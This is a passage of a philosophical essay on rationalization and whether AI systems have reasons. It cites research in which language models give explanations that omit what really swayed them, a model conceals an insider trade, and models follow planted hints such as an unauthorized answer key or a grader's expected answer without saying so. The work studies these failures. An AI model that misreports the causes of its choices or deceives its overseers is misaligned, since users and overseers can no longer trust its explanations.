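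Schwitzgebel extends the definition to acts by saying that a person who rationalizes an act rationalizes the belief that the act was good. This is not enough for a buyer who wants to know why the purchasing assistant chose supplier B. The assistant could have excellent grounds for thinking B a good choice and still have chosen it because it was first on the list, so a definition for acts has to mention what caused the act. An agent rationalizes an act if he performed it, offers a reason that makes the act appear reasonable to himself or others, and comes to accept this as the reason for which he acted, but something very different caused the act.

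Beliefs also differ from acts in that a person can later come to hold them for a better reason. A mathematician who believes a theorem on a hunch and then finds a proof isn't rationalizing, since the proof now supports her belief. An act is over once it is done, so a reason the agent acquires later can't become the reason he did it.

In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2017) define rationalization differently. A person rationalizes when something with little bearing on whether a conclusion is true, such as self-interest, leads them to favour it and then biases how they look for and assess justifications. In a draft of the paper, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) say that people who rationalize typically end up more confident than they should be, if not mistaken.

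### Four features in one word

In the everyday sense, "rationalizing" combines four features: the speaker gives the reason after the act, the reason is not the one the speaker acted on, the speaker sincerely believes it, and it flatters the speaker. Any of these can occur without the other three. The supplier example shows this if a human clerk, who undoubtedly has beliefs and so can be sincere, replaces the assistant.

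Suppose that the clerk picked B because the buyer had praised it, but hasn't noticed that this was why. The next day he jokes that he only chose B to please the buyer. His explanation is true, he doesn't mean it, and it does him no credit, so it resembles a rationalization only in coming after the choice. Or suppose that the clerk says, before ordering, that he will take B because it is first on the list and he can't be bothered to read on, when he really wants to give the business to a cousin who works there. This explanation resembles a rationalization only in that the stated reason is not the operative one, since he gives it in advance, doesn't believe it and looks lazy.

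A reason can also be sincere without being flattering, false or given after the fact. A clerk who admits beforehand that he is taking B because he is too tired to compare prices may be right about himself. The oddest case is a reason that is only flattering. The clerk announces that he is choosing B for its fast delivery and thinks he is lying, since he believes he is doing his cousin a favour. In fact he would have dropped B at once had it been slow, so the creditable reason was the one he acted on, although he did not believe it.

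These features help to distinguish kinds of false explanation. A liar offers a reason he does not believe, as the clerk does when he keeps quiet about his cousin. He does not meet Schwitzgebel's third condition, which requires him to accept the reason himself. Someone who confabulates does believe the reason, but has unknowingly filled a gap in what he knows about himself. A clerk who chose B because of its place on the list might sincerely say that the name sounded familiar, which makes him look no better and is not meant as an excuse. A person who rationalizes, in Jones and Schwitzgebel's narrower sense, is also trying to make the act seem reasonable, as when a clerk who dislikes the thought of currying favour settles on delivery times as his reason. Confabulation and rationalization are hard to separate in practice, since "it delivers faster" can both fill a gap and supply an excuse.

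Whether a reason was operative does not depend on when the speaker states it:

| | The reason was operative | The reason was not operative |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated before the act** | The clerk says that he will choose B for its speed, and its speed leads him to choose it | The clerk talks himself into B by citing its speed, when what moves him is the buyer's praise |
| **Stated after the act** | The clerk says that he chose B for its speed, and he did (a Davidsonian rationalization) | The clerk says that he chose B for its speed, when what moved him was the buyer's praise (a post hoc rationalization) |

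Most true Davidsonian rationalizations also come after the act, because people usually ask for a reason once an act has caught their attention. A reason given before the act can still be false, because people also talk themselves into things. Schwitzgebel and Ellis's 2017 definition of rationalization fits this kind of biased search for reasons just as well as an excuse made afterwards, and *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020) denies that making up reasons after an act is the paradigm case.

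Timing does matter in one way, because stating a reason in advance can lead a person to act on it. If the clerk learns that B has become slow, for example, he may feel obliged to switch because he has already told everyone that he cares about speed.

### Experiments on people's reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed studies in which something had demonstrably influenced people who then denied it. Gascón (2021), in *Why Did You Really Do It?*, describes several of them. In the best known, 52 people evaluated four identical pairs of stockings, chose one and explained their choice. They favoured the stockings towards the right, a preference that chance alone would produce less than one time in forty. Only a quarter of them needed prompting to explain themselves, and most cited the knit, weave, sheerness, elasticity or workmanship. Nobody mentioned position,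 and when the researchers suggested it, the participants denied that it had played any part.

Other studies also suggest that people may overlook something that influenced them or report an influence that had no effect. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are many onlookers, but their participants insisted, however the researchers asked, that the others had not affected them. In another experiment, people predicted how much electric shock they would accept. Telling some of them that the shocks would do "no permanent damage" made no difference to their predictions, but most of those who were told this said that it had influenced them.

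Nisbett and Wilson chose influences that would surprise people, because someone can be right about a familiar influence without any special insight. Gascón gives the example of a man who says he bought a bottle of water because he was thirsty. He is surely right, but a stranger watching him would say the same. Nisbett and his colleague Lee Ross concluded that people are mostly right about the causes of their behaviour if and only if an observer with similar information would be right too. Wilson later compared people's explanations with observers' across several studies and found them almost equally accurate. Nisbett and Ross's conclusion is more troubling than the claim that people are always wrong about themselves, because if people reach true and false explanations by the same kind of inference, a listener can't use the speaker's confidence to tell them apart.

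In choice blindness experiments, people explain choices they did not make. The experimenter secretly swaps the option a person picked for one they rejected, then asks for their reasons. Petter Johansson and colleagues published such an experiment in 2005. The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, cites it for how detailed and elaborate people's justifications can be. If someone praises a feature that only the rejected option has, that feature cannot be the reason for their original choice.

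In a related 2010 experiment, Tali Sharot and colleagues tricked people into believing they had subliminally chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Those who thought they had picked Greece began to like Greece more, and those who thought they had picked Thailand showed the opposite change. This method avoids an objection to older studies, in which people may have rated their choices more highly afterward because they had preferred them from the start.

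Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, accepts that people rationalize but thinks psychologists have oversold the evidence. The largest effect that Sharot's group reported was an average change of about 0.07 on a six-point scale, or roughly one per cent. Jack Brehm's 1956 experiment, often cited as a classic, found a shift of about 0.9 points on an eight-point scale. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith's founding study of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own attitudes, found 1.4 points on an eleven-point scale, with 20 people in each group. These figures put limits on how far people change their attitudes to fit what they have done, but they do not measure how often people are wrong about their reasons, since a person can completely misreport a motive without coming to like anything more.

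Stafford objects to the interpretation of the stockings study. He argues that asking someone which of four identical pairs is best is asking an impossible question, and that the person might quite rationally give and defend an implausible answer. He adds that participants who do not know which conditions the experimenters are comparing may fail to report a factor even if they have access to their reasons. A shopper sees one arrangement of stockings, while the effect of position appears only when someone compares many choices. The bystanders' situation was similar, although they were asked a sensible question. The objection has less force against the electric shock experiment, where people claimed an influence that the comparison between the groups did not show.

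### Which kind of reason the experiments show to be false

Nisbett and Wilson wrote of "influences", "causes" and "reasons" without separating them. Gascón classifies the influence their experiments uncovered, the position of the stockings on the table, as an explanatory reason, in the way that a drug's side effects can explain why someone answers aggressively. It was not a normative reason, because identical stockings give nobody a reason to prefer one pair, and he thinks it was not a motivating reason either, because the participants never considered position. On his reading, the participants offered what they took to be their motivating reasons, but these did not explain their choices.

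That reading goes a little further than the stockings experiment allows. A shopper might have handled the pair on the right last, formed the impression that it was sheerer, and chosen it for that reason. Her belief was false, but Davidson's account lets false beliefs rationalize acts. "It was sheerer" would then have been her operative reason, and position would only have caused her belief. Another shopper might have simply reached for the pair on the right and thought of sheerness only when somebody asked, in which case her answer was a post hoc rationalization. Both shoppers would give the same answer and contribute to the same preference for the right. So the experiment shows that their praise for the stockings was false, but it cannot by itself show that a belief in the stockings' sheerness played no part in their choices.

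Gascón also infers that the reasons people find convincing sometimes move them. He bases this on a finding by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues that people solve logical problems better when they argue about them or hear arguments, and that the arguments helped more than the confidence of the people who made them. But outside the laboratory, nobody can be sure whether a reason moved someone on a given occasion. Gascón therefore proposes that when we judge whether an act was justified, we give much less weight to whether the stated reason motivated it.

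He would test a justification differently. It must cite real facts, which the participants' praise for the stockings did not do, and it should cohere with the reasons the person gives and acts on in similar cases. Someone who helps a stranger "because he needed help" but ignores the next stranger in the same need, when more people are around, may need to explain the difference.

The coherence test is less independent of motive than Gascón suggests. If the clerk cites delivery times today but orders from the slowest supplier tomorrow, after the buyer has praised it, his justifications don't cohere. That inconsistency is also evidence that the buyer's praise, rather than delivery speed, influences his choices.

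### Whether a made-up reason can be useful

Cushman argues that making up reasons after acting is useful, even though those reasons are false as explanations. Much human behaviour comes from instincts, habits and social norms, which do not work by weighing beliefs and desires. Because evolution, experience and culture have shaped them, they generally guide people well and contain information that a person's explicit reasoning may lack. Someone who asks what beliefs and desires would have made her action sensible, and then adopts them, makes some of that information available to her reasoning.

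His simplest example is an infant who crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the infant later forms that belief to make sense of what it did, it has a false account of its own behaviour but a true belief about heights. Similarly, women in Fiji avoid certain kinds of seafood during pregnancy because there is a taboo on them. Most of these foods are toxic and especially risky for a fetus, although few of the women know exactly why. A mother who explains her own obedience by supposing that the fish are dangerous can draw conclusions that she couldn't draw from the taboo alone, such as that she shouldn't feed them to her baby or to sick people.

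An obvious worry is that many false beliefs would also make an act look sensible. A woman who instinctively recoils from a snake could conclude that snakes shoot crossbows. Cushman's answer is that rationalizing should approximate Bayesian inference, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. For each candidate belief,

P(belief | recoiling) ∝ P(recoiling | belief) × P(belief).

The left side is the probability of the belief once she has seen herself recoil. It is proportional to the probability that someone with that belief would recoil, multiplied by how probable the belief was beforehand. "Snakes bite" and "snakes shoot crossbows" would both make recoiling likely, but what she already knows about animals makes the second very improbable. Computer scientists use the same kind of inference to work out an agent's goals from its behaviour, and Cushman thinks people do something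 similar when they infer one another's mental states.

If he is right, a post hoc rationalization of one act can become a Davidsonian rationalization of the next. Once the infant believes that heights are dangerous, it may keep away from an edge for that reason, and an explanation that cites the belief will then be true. The belief still does not explain the first time, when the infant acted on instinct.

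In a commentary published with Cushman's article, the philosopher Neil Levy makes what is probably the best objection, that the information people extract in this way can make their later acts worse. Shoppers who invent differences between identical products become willing to pay more for them. Members of a cult whose prophecy has failed often become more committed, apparently to explain to themselves why they have given it so much. *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020) likewise holds that rationalizing introduces errors into the beliefs about the world that a person needs for planning. *Rationalization is irrational and self-serving, but useful* (2020) agrees that rationalizing is useful, but for a different reason, which is that it protects people's view of themselves as competent and moral and so keeps them motivated.

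Cushman anticipates part of this, since he claims only that rationalizing is beneficial on average. His argument works when the real cause of an act carried some information. If the clerk's buyer praises suppliers that have served the company well, a clerk who follows the praise and afterwards decides that B must be reliable will probably have learned something true. If he took B because of its place on an unordered list, the same inference teaches him nothing about B but makes him more confident. The clerk cannot tell these situations apart by introspection, because he rationalized as a result of not knowing what moved him. How often people are in each situation is an empirical question, and Cushman supports his claim about the average mainly with an evolutionary argument and examples, not with measurements of whether people who rationalize more make better plans.

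## Whether an AI system has reasons for an explanation to cite

Davidson's first condition, C1, requires an agent with a pro attitude and a belief. Nobody doubts that the man who poisons Charles wants things, so the only open question in his case is which want made him act. The supplier example has so far rested on the assumption that the purchasing assistant also has wants and beliefs, which a critic could reject. If a buyer says of the assistant, "It wanted a quick delivery and believed B was quicker," the critic can reply that it neither wanted nor believed anything. Whether the critic is right depends partly on how language models work and partly on what wants and beliefs are.

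### Two views of wants and beliefs

On one view, wants and beliefs are states with characteristic causes and effects. The assistant believes that B is quicker if the delivery times in its file have put the model in a state that does what such a belief would do. The state should change when someone corrects B's figure. It should lead the assistant to name B when the buyer asks for the quickest supplier, and to allow fewer days for B's parts when it drafts a production schedule. A want for quick delivery would be a second state that leads the assistant to favour whichever supplier it takes to be quickest, on this list or any other, and to look for delivery times when the file has none. For the buyer's sentence to explain the choice, these two states must also have caused the choice together.

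Researchers can look for such states by altering a neural network's internals and observing how its output changes. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) describes a method that associates a network's neurons, the simple units that make it up, with propositions for which they supply reasons. The paper reports that intervening on a network in line with these reasons changes its behaviour in the expected way. On the causal view, this is the right sort of evidence, but it bears mainly on the belief component of a primary reason, because knowing which propositions a neuron supplies reasons for does not show whether the system wants anything.

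On the other view, an agent has whatever wants and beliefs the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Davidson held a view of this kind, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains through the case of an interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language. The interpreter must work out what they mean and what they believe at the same time, and can do so only by assuming that they are mostly right and mostly consistent. Davidson concluded that nobody can assign beliefs one at a time, because each makes sense only together with the agent's other beliefs, preferences and intentions.

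A single choice of B is therefore too little evidence for the buyer's sentence. If the assistant picks the quickest supplier from ten different lists and warns the buyer about likely delays, an interpreter has good grounds for saying that it wants quick deliveries. But suppose it picks the slowest supplier and calls it the quickest when the buyer slightly rewords the request. If this happens often enough, no set of wants and beliefs will fit what it does, and on this view it has none.

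Davidson thought both that interpretation settles which attitudes an agent has and that attitudes cause acts. He could hold both views because he took mental events to be physical events under another description, with no strict law connecting the mental and physical descriptions. So an engineer who finds no neuron for the assistant's want has not shown that the want is missing. Even when a want makes sense of the choice, an interpreter must still ask whether it caused the choice.

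### The dispute over explainable AI

Philosophers have argued about machines' reasons mostly in connection with explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of opaque systems understandable. Their usual examples are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled data to sort cases into categories, such as prisoners likely or unlikely to reoffend.

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that people can often judge whether an automated decision is justified from an explanation that cites something like beliefs and desires, even if it does not describe the network's computations. He starts from the fact that machines now do jobs that people used to do. We accept a parole officer's reasons without asking for a complete account of the officer's brain, which is as hard to follow step by step as a neural network. Unless something else tells against it, he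 thinks, the same standard should apply to both. (*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects this parity because people often hold themselves to the reasons they have given.)

Zerilli then argues that such explanations are good enough in their own right because they are brief and support predictions. If a council bans tall buildings, the public learns more from hearing that the council believed the ban was necessary to protect recreational areas than from scans of its members' brains. If the explanation is right, it should also let an observer predict the council's later decisions much better than chance.

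Zerilli then applies this to machines through Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. For example, anyone playing against a chess computer does best to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli denies that machines "literally possess beliefs and desires", but he regards such talk as more than a figure of speech. He thinks that something in the machine plays the part that beliefs and desires play in explaining people.

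In a network that scores prisoners for parole, the counterparts of beliefs are the facts it receives about a prisoner and the generalizations it has learned. Suppose one generalization is that prisoners are high-risk if their offence rates above 8 on a ten-point scale and they are over 21. Anyone who knows this can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence rated 7 will get a low score. The counterpart of a desire is the network's goal of assigning risk scores. Zerilli concedes that attributing this desire is somewhat trivial, since it comes close to saying that the system wants to do what it does.

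Finally, he argues that existing methods already produce explanations of this kind. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues used a method called LIME, which probes how a model's output changes around a particular case, on a network trained to tell wolves from huskies. The network relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. Zerilli restates the finding as a piece of reasoning that a reader can see at once is bad: snow indicates a wolf, this picture has snow in it, so this is a wolf.

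The argument is weakest where Zerilli moves from prediction to reasons. He says that to know why something was done, we must know that the factors we cite were operative, and he takes the operative factors to be those from which we could reliably predict the same outcome. But one of his own examples counts against this. In it, a model scores prisoners by age and criminal history, which correlate with race, but never receives their race. An explanation that cites race might still predict the scores accurately. Zerilli calls such an explanation misleading to some degree but valuable, since it points to a real pattern. It is valuable to someone who wants to know whether the scores are fair, but it is false as a claim about the model's reason, because race was not among the facts the model could act on. The case of Charles has the same difficulty, since we could have predicted the poisoning from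 either mercy or malice.

*Justifiability and AI* sets a stricter standard, arguing that an effective explanation should supply the motivating reason. It criticizes algorithms that approximate an opaque model after the fact, because users cannot tell from these approximations what is happening inside the model.

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue for explanations that give reasons on the basis of moral responsibility. In their example, a company uses a hiring system that ranks April, a Black woman, last. If her race or sex decided the ranking and no person made the decision, there may be nobody to blame. They conclude that a person such as Herbert, the human resources manager, should often make the final decision. But people are responsible only for what they are in a position to know. If Herbert follows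 the ranking without knowing what it is based on, he may be responsible for rejecting April's application but not for discriminating against her, although he did both in one act. He therefore needs an explanation of the system's recommendation, and Baum and colleagues think that reasons suit him best, especially when he disagrees with the system and has to decide whether he or the system is right.

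This is a strong argument that it would be useful for systems to have reasons they could give, but it does not show that they have any. Baum and colleagues treat that as a further question, and examine whether and how reason explanations could be made to fit AI systems. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues answer it more directly. Their argument begins with the usefulness of AI systems, which people adopt because the systems work well. From this they argue that a system's practical reasons and reasoning can be an appropriate way to explain its outputs.

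The weak point here is the step from working well to having reasons. Suppose a clerk sorts the list of suppliers by speed every morning and the assistant always takes the first name. The assistant will buy well, and there will be good reasons for everything it does, but they will be the clerk's reasons. A defender could answer that the assistant would stop buying well if somebody shuffled the list, and that a system that works well in many different circumstances probably does respond to the considerations that matter. That is a better argument, but it rests on how the system behaves when conditions change, not on its usefulness.

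The introduction to *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (2025), an interview with a philosopher on Schmidt and Baum's side, raises a different doubt. Current AI systems plausibly lack the power both to do a thing and to refrain from it. People have this power, but a fragile glass does not, since it breaks whenever something strikes it hard enough. Some theories make this power essential to agency, but neither C1 nor C2 mentions it, so a Davidsonian could grant the point and still say that the assistant acted for a reason.

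Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that Zerilli and Baum et al. are mistaken on either view of reasons. If reasons are causal or dispositional states, then some state of the model must amount to a normative attitude, that is, to taking a consideration to count in favour of an act. Graff finds it unclear how any state of an opaque model could amount to this. Snow affects the wolf network's output, but that effect is not itself a judgement that snow supports the answer "wolf".

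If reasons depend instead on interpretation, then an explanation by reasons has to show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to accurately answer further questions about what the decision-maker saw in the decision. The decision-maker must also have concerns and beliefs that we can recognize, and it is hard to say what a wolf network cares about. Graff concludes that causal explanations suit these models better, and warns that talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much of the systems and rely on them too heavily. Taylor (2023) similarly argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the moral grounds for a right to explanation require something difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems.

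Both halves of Graff's argument have a gap. Graff argues that it is unclear how a model's states could ground a normative attitude, but they might do so in some way nobody has yet described. Philosophers don't agree on how brain states do it, either. Graff therefore needs a relevant difference between brains and models. In the case of a wolf network, there is a clear one. A person who thinks that snow is evidence of a wolf can doubt this, weigh it against the animal's ears and give it up, and the network can't. The objection from interpretation asks for more than Davidson did. Davidson counted a man's yen to drink paint as part of a primary reason, even though the man could say nothing about what makes drinking paint worthwhile. But we can make sense of the man only because he has many other concerns that we recognize, whereas the wolf network has nothing else for an interpreter to go on.

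### From classifiers to language models

Language-model agents, in which a language model takes actions as well as writing replies, differ from classifiers in ways that help each side. They fare better against Graff's objections. If the buyer asks why speed matters, the assistant can reply that the production line will run out of parts in four days. It can weigh this against the price, and change its recommendation if the buyer says that there are parts in the warehouse. This gives an interpreter much more to work with than the wolf network does. However, Graff also requires the answers to be accurate, and one would expect the assistant to give fluent answers about what it cares about whether or not they were true.

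*Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff's doctoral dissertation, examines how AI systems, both in general and of particular types, relate to moral and practical reasons. For classifiers alone, Graff's 2025 argument is stronger than Zerilli's, since the beliefs and desires Zerilli attributes to them only summarize which inputs lead to which outputs. Graff's argument would need extra premises to cover a system that answers questions about its own concerns.

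Zerilli's argument also changes for language-model agents. He is least comfortable attributing desires to classifiers, and an agent is a more promising candidate. He suggests that a chess program or a thermostat has a goal in a fuller sense than a classifier does, because it seeks to reach or keep a state when something disturbs it. An assistant that finds B's website down, phones B's sales desk and then tries another supplier would behave similarly.

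But he also assumes that supervised learning systems have no ulterior motives. A parole officer may have a secret connection with a prisoner, so the officer's beliefs about reoffending are not always enough to explain the decision. Zerilli says we can always safely assume that a machine aims to act on its beliefs, because such machines are too simple to deceive. That was reasonable for the networks he had in mind, but it fails in the praise case, where the assistant has good information about delivery times and picks the supplier the buyer likes. If a language model has wants at all, it can have more than one, and its training may have made pleasing the user one of them.

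People apply LIME to a classifier from outside, while the assistant's explanation comes from the same model that made the choice. An outside method may approximate a model poorly, but it gains nothing from the buyer's approval.

Another approach is to set aside inner states and consider what a speaker commits itself to. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* takes this standard from the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom giving a reason means undertaking commitments that one must repair or withdraw when they prove incompatible. The paper applies it to one short answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. One answer is too small a sample to support a conclusion about language models, but the standard is easy to apply to the assistant. If it says it chose B for speed, it should be ready to drop B, or take back the explanation,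 when it learns that B has become slow.

### Davidson's doubt about typed conversation

In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson discussed Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. If judges could not reliably tell them apart, Turing thought, there would be little point in denying that the machine thinks. Davidson objected that the judge sees too little outward behaviour. He did not object to relying on outward behaviour alone, since on his account interpreters never have anything else.

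To find out what speakers mean by a word, an interpreter has to see what they apply it to. A judge reading typed messages can observe only how the machine's words relate to other words. The messages make sense to the judge because they are in the judge's own language, but this does not show that the machine means anything by them. If the machine means nothing by them, it has not said that B is quicker, and a judge who credits it with that belief has read the belief into the text.

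An assistant that can use tools gives the interpreter more to observe. Suppose it looks up delivery times, places an order with B and reads the tracking notices. When B's lorry breaks down, it tells the buyer that the parts will be late and orders some from C. The interpreter can see the lorry, the order and the empty shelf, and can check whether the assistant's words vary with them. This supplies some of the evidence missing from the typed conversation about what "B" and "late" refer to and whether the assistant is trying to get the parts on time.

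Although the tracking notices reach the model as text, they do more than lengthen the typed conversation, because they make the assistant's words depend on events that the interpreter can observe independently. A buyer in another city also learns about the lorry through text. A harder problem is how the assistant got its words. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson imagined that lightning in a swamp accidentally produced an exact physical copy of him. He held that the copy would mean nothing by its words, because it had never learned them in contact with the things they stand for. A language model learned most of its words from text that people wrote about things such as lorries and suppliers. Watching the assistant place orders cannot settle whether this history is the right kind to give its words meaning, or whether it belongs only to the people who wrote the text.

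### Whether the objective belongs to the model

Even if the assistant means what it writes, the desire in its explanation may not be its own, since the buyer might have typed "get the parts quickly" at the start of the conversation. Shkolnikov raises this problem about language models that appear to deceive people in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a September 2026 preprint. He defines deceit as misrepresenting what the system knows, with the intent both to mislead someone and to achieve an objective, which may come from outside the system. He worries that researchers infer too much from outputs that merely look deceptive.

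Shkolnikov imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and says that it will not admit it, but nothing in the system chose concealment for its effect on anybody. A language model's output also depends partly on chance, because the model scores possible next words and the software often draws one at random according to those scores. Shkolnikov therefore looks at which report the scores made most likely before the draw. If the assistant's scores made C much more likely and the draw happened to produce B, the draw was a mere cause of the choice, and no fact about delivery explains why the assistant named B and not C.

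He also argues that a later explanation is poor evidence of an earlier state. Suppose a model is told to choose a secret number and answers only "DONE". If this game is repeated many times with no randomness until the model is asked for the number, every run reaches the same internal state. If only the last reply is random, different runs may reveal different numbers, even though the model could not have had a different number in mind each time. The question also adds words to the conversation, which changes the state the model answers from. The buyer's "why B?" does the same, and by then the choice of B is already part of the text the model works from.

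An explanation produced in this way may be what Shkolnikov calls a confabulation, a rationale that the model generates after its choice is on record and that does not report a reason that caused the choice. This is close to Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it, though the model may not even have had the reason at the time. Someone who says that such an explanation "merely rationalizes" the choice is using "rationalizes" in its thin sense and adding, with "merely", that the reason did not cause the choice.

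To show that a motive influenced a model's choice, Shkolnikov compares two kinds of false report. A trader who denies an illegal trade keeps the profit, whereas one who confesses to a trade that never happened gains nothing. If a model leans towards false reports only when they bring an advantage, this is evidence that the advantage contributes to its preference. Shkolnikov tested two families of open-weight models in guessing games and stock trading. He found that behaviour could look deceptive without the proposed mechanism behind it, but also that there was direct evidence that what the recipient knows can causally affect a model's preference for deceiving.

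Even then, Shkolnikov argues, the strategy need not be the model's own. Someone who reads out a misleading script deceives the listener, but the strategy came from whoever wrote it. In an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and hid this from its manager. Shkolnikov holds that the prompt supplied the role and the objective, so the result does not show that the model developed an aim to deceive on its own. He adds that rewording the instructions substantially changed how often the model made the trade.

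For Davidson's purposes, however, it doesn't matter where a want came from. His pro attitudes include social conventions and economic prejudices, which people mostly pick up from others. An employee whose manager tells her to get the parts quickly may come to want quick delivery, and if that want leads her to choose B, it is her reason, even though her choices would change if the manager's instructions did. The assistant's case depends on whether it has taken up the objective, so that the objective guides how it deals with new facts, or only produces the words that the prompt calls for.

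The trading experiment allows both readings because its output can be described either as an investment manager denying a trade to avoid getting into trouble or as a language model continuing a story about an investment manager. A novelist's reason for writing a character's lie is not the character's reason for telling it. If the model is related to the assistant as a novelist is to a character, "it wanted a quick delivery" may be true of the assistant as the conversation portrays it but false of the model. The comparison helps less when an order goes through and B sends an invoice, because the choice then has effects outside any story.

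### Consequences for both kinds of rationalization

If the assistant literally has wants and beliefs, on either view, then both meanings of "rationalize" apply to it much as they do to the human clerk, and its reply is a Davidsonian rationalization in the delivery case and a post hoc one in the praise case.

Many people would prefer to say that the assistant has wants and beliefs only in the sense that it is convenient to interpret it that way. They may do so, but then the accusation that it is making excuses has the same standing as the credit for acting on good reasons, and it would be inconsistent to take the accusation literally while dismissing the credit as a figure of speech. A critic who says that the assistant really wanted to please the buyer, and covered this up by talking about delivery times, attributes to it a want, a belief and an attempt to justify itself. That takes more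 interpretation than saying that it chose B for speed.

If the assistant has no attitudes, neither meaning of "rationalization" applies. In the praise case, "B delivers faster" is then an inaccurate report of what produced the output, like the reading of a faulty gauge, and the assistant is neither making excuses nor deceiving itself. In the delivery case, the reply correctly identifies the delivery times as what led to B, but it cannot give the assistant's reason for choosing B, because the assistant had none. The reply can still be faithful, and the buyer can still check whether the assistant would have named B if the file had listed different delivery times. That check doesn't require knowing whether the assistant wants anything.

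## Experiments that move an answer with a hint the model does not mention

A buyer who suspects that praise swayed the purchasing assistant can test this without looking inside the model. The buyer sends the same request and the same list in two separate conversations and praises B in only one of them. If the assistant repeatedly picks C without the praise and B with it, the praise affects the choice. If it still explains choosing B by delivery times alone, its explanation omits the effect of the praise.

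Researchers apply this paired design to multiple-choice questions, where a changed answer is easy to see. A model answers a question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor. Most call the chain of thought faithful if it does and unfaithful if it doesn't. A single switch is weaker evidence of the hint's influence than a difference across many questions, because almost any change to a prompt can change the answer of a model that was close to undecided.

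The comparison is necessary because a chain of thought does not cause an answer merely by coming before it, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out.

### From suggested answers to reasoning models

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they added misleading features to questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts a supposed expert suggested an answer, and in others the position of the answers in the worked examples followed a pattern. The models' answers moved towards the options these features favoured, but their chains of thought never mentioned the features.

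Since then, companies have trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they reply. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. According to Young, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so lack of space is unlikely to explain the omissions. Training that rewarded the models only for outcomes improved these rates a little and then stopped helping.

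Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions from the same two sources. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. On average, the hints moved between 20 and 45 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Five of the hints were sentences or tags that a chain of thought could mention, and together they moved 10,276 answers. The sixth put the wrong option first in the list, as in the supplier example, and moved only 186.

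Young judged the chains of thought in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. The second method searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as a mention. If it found none, a panel of three other language models voted. The table gives the percentage of switched answers whose chain of thought each method counted as faithful.

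| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags in the prompt give this option as the answer key | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4 | 88.4 |
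| All five hints | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. A likely reason is that a model can mention the professor's opinion in its chain of thought, then work through the question and present the result as its own. A phrase search counts this as a mention, but a judge looking for dependence may not. The difference matters for Davidson's account because one can mention something without giving it as one's reason. A clerk who says "I know you like B, but I chose it for its speed" has mentioned the buyer's praise and denied acting on it.

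The rates also varied widely between models, from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader standard for what counts as a mention and possible updates to the model. The rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model. Young's newest models, all open-weight, came out in late 2025 and early 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about the closed frontier models that companies have released since.

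Young also compared the chain of thought with the final reply, which is often all that a user reads. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the replies did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its replies. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but replies may also omit the hint because they are short and state little more than the answer. A keyword count can't distinguish between these explanations.

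### Contradictory answers without any hint

These experiments do not show whether the problem occurs without a planted hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for it with pairs of ordinary questions that cannot have the same answer, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" They gave 4,834 such pairs to 15 models from six developers and to a baseline model trained only to predict text. Each model answered each question ten times.

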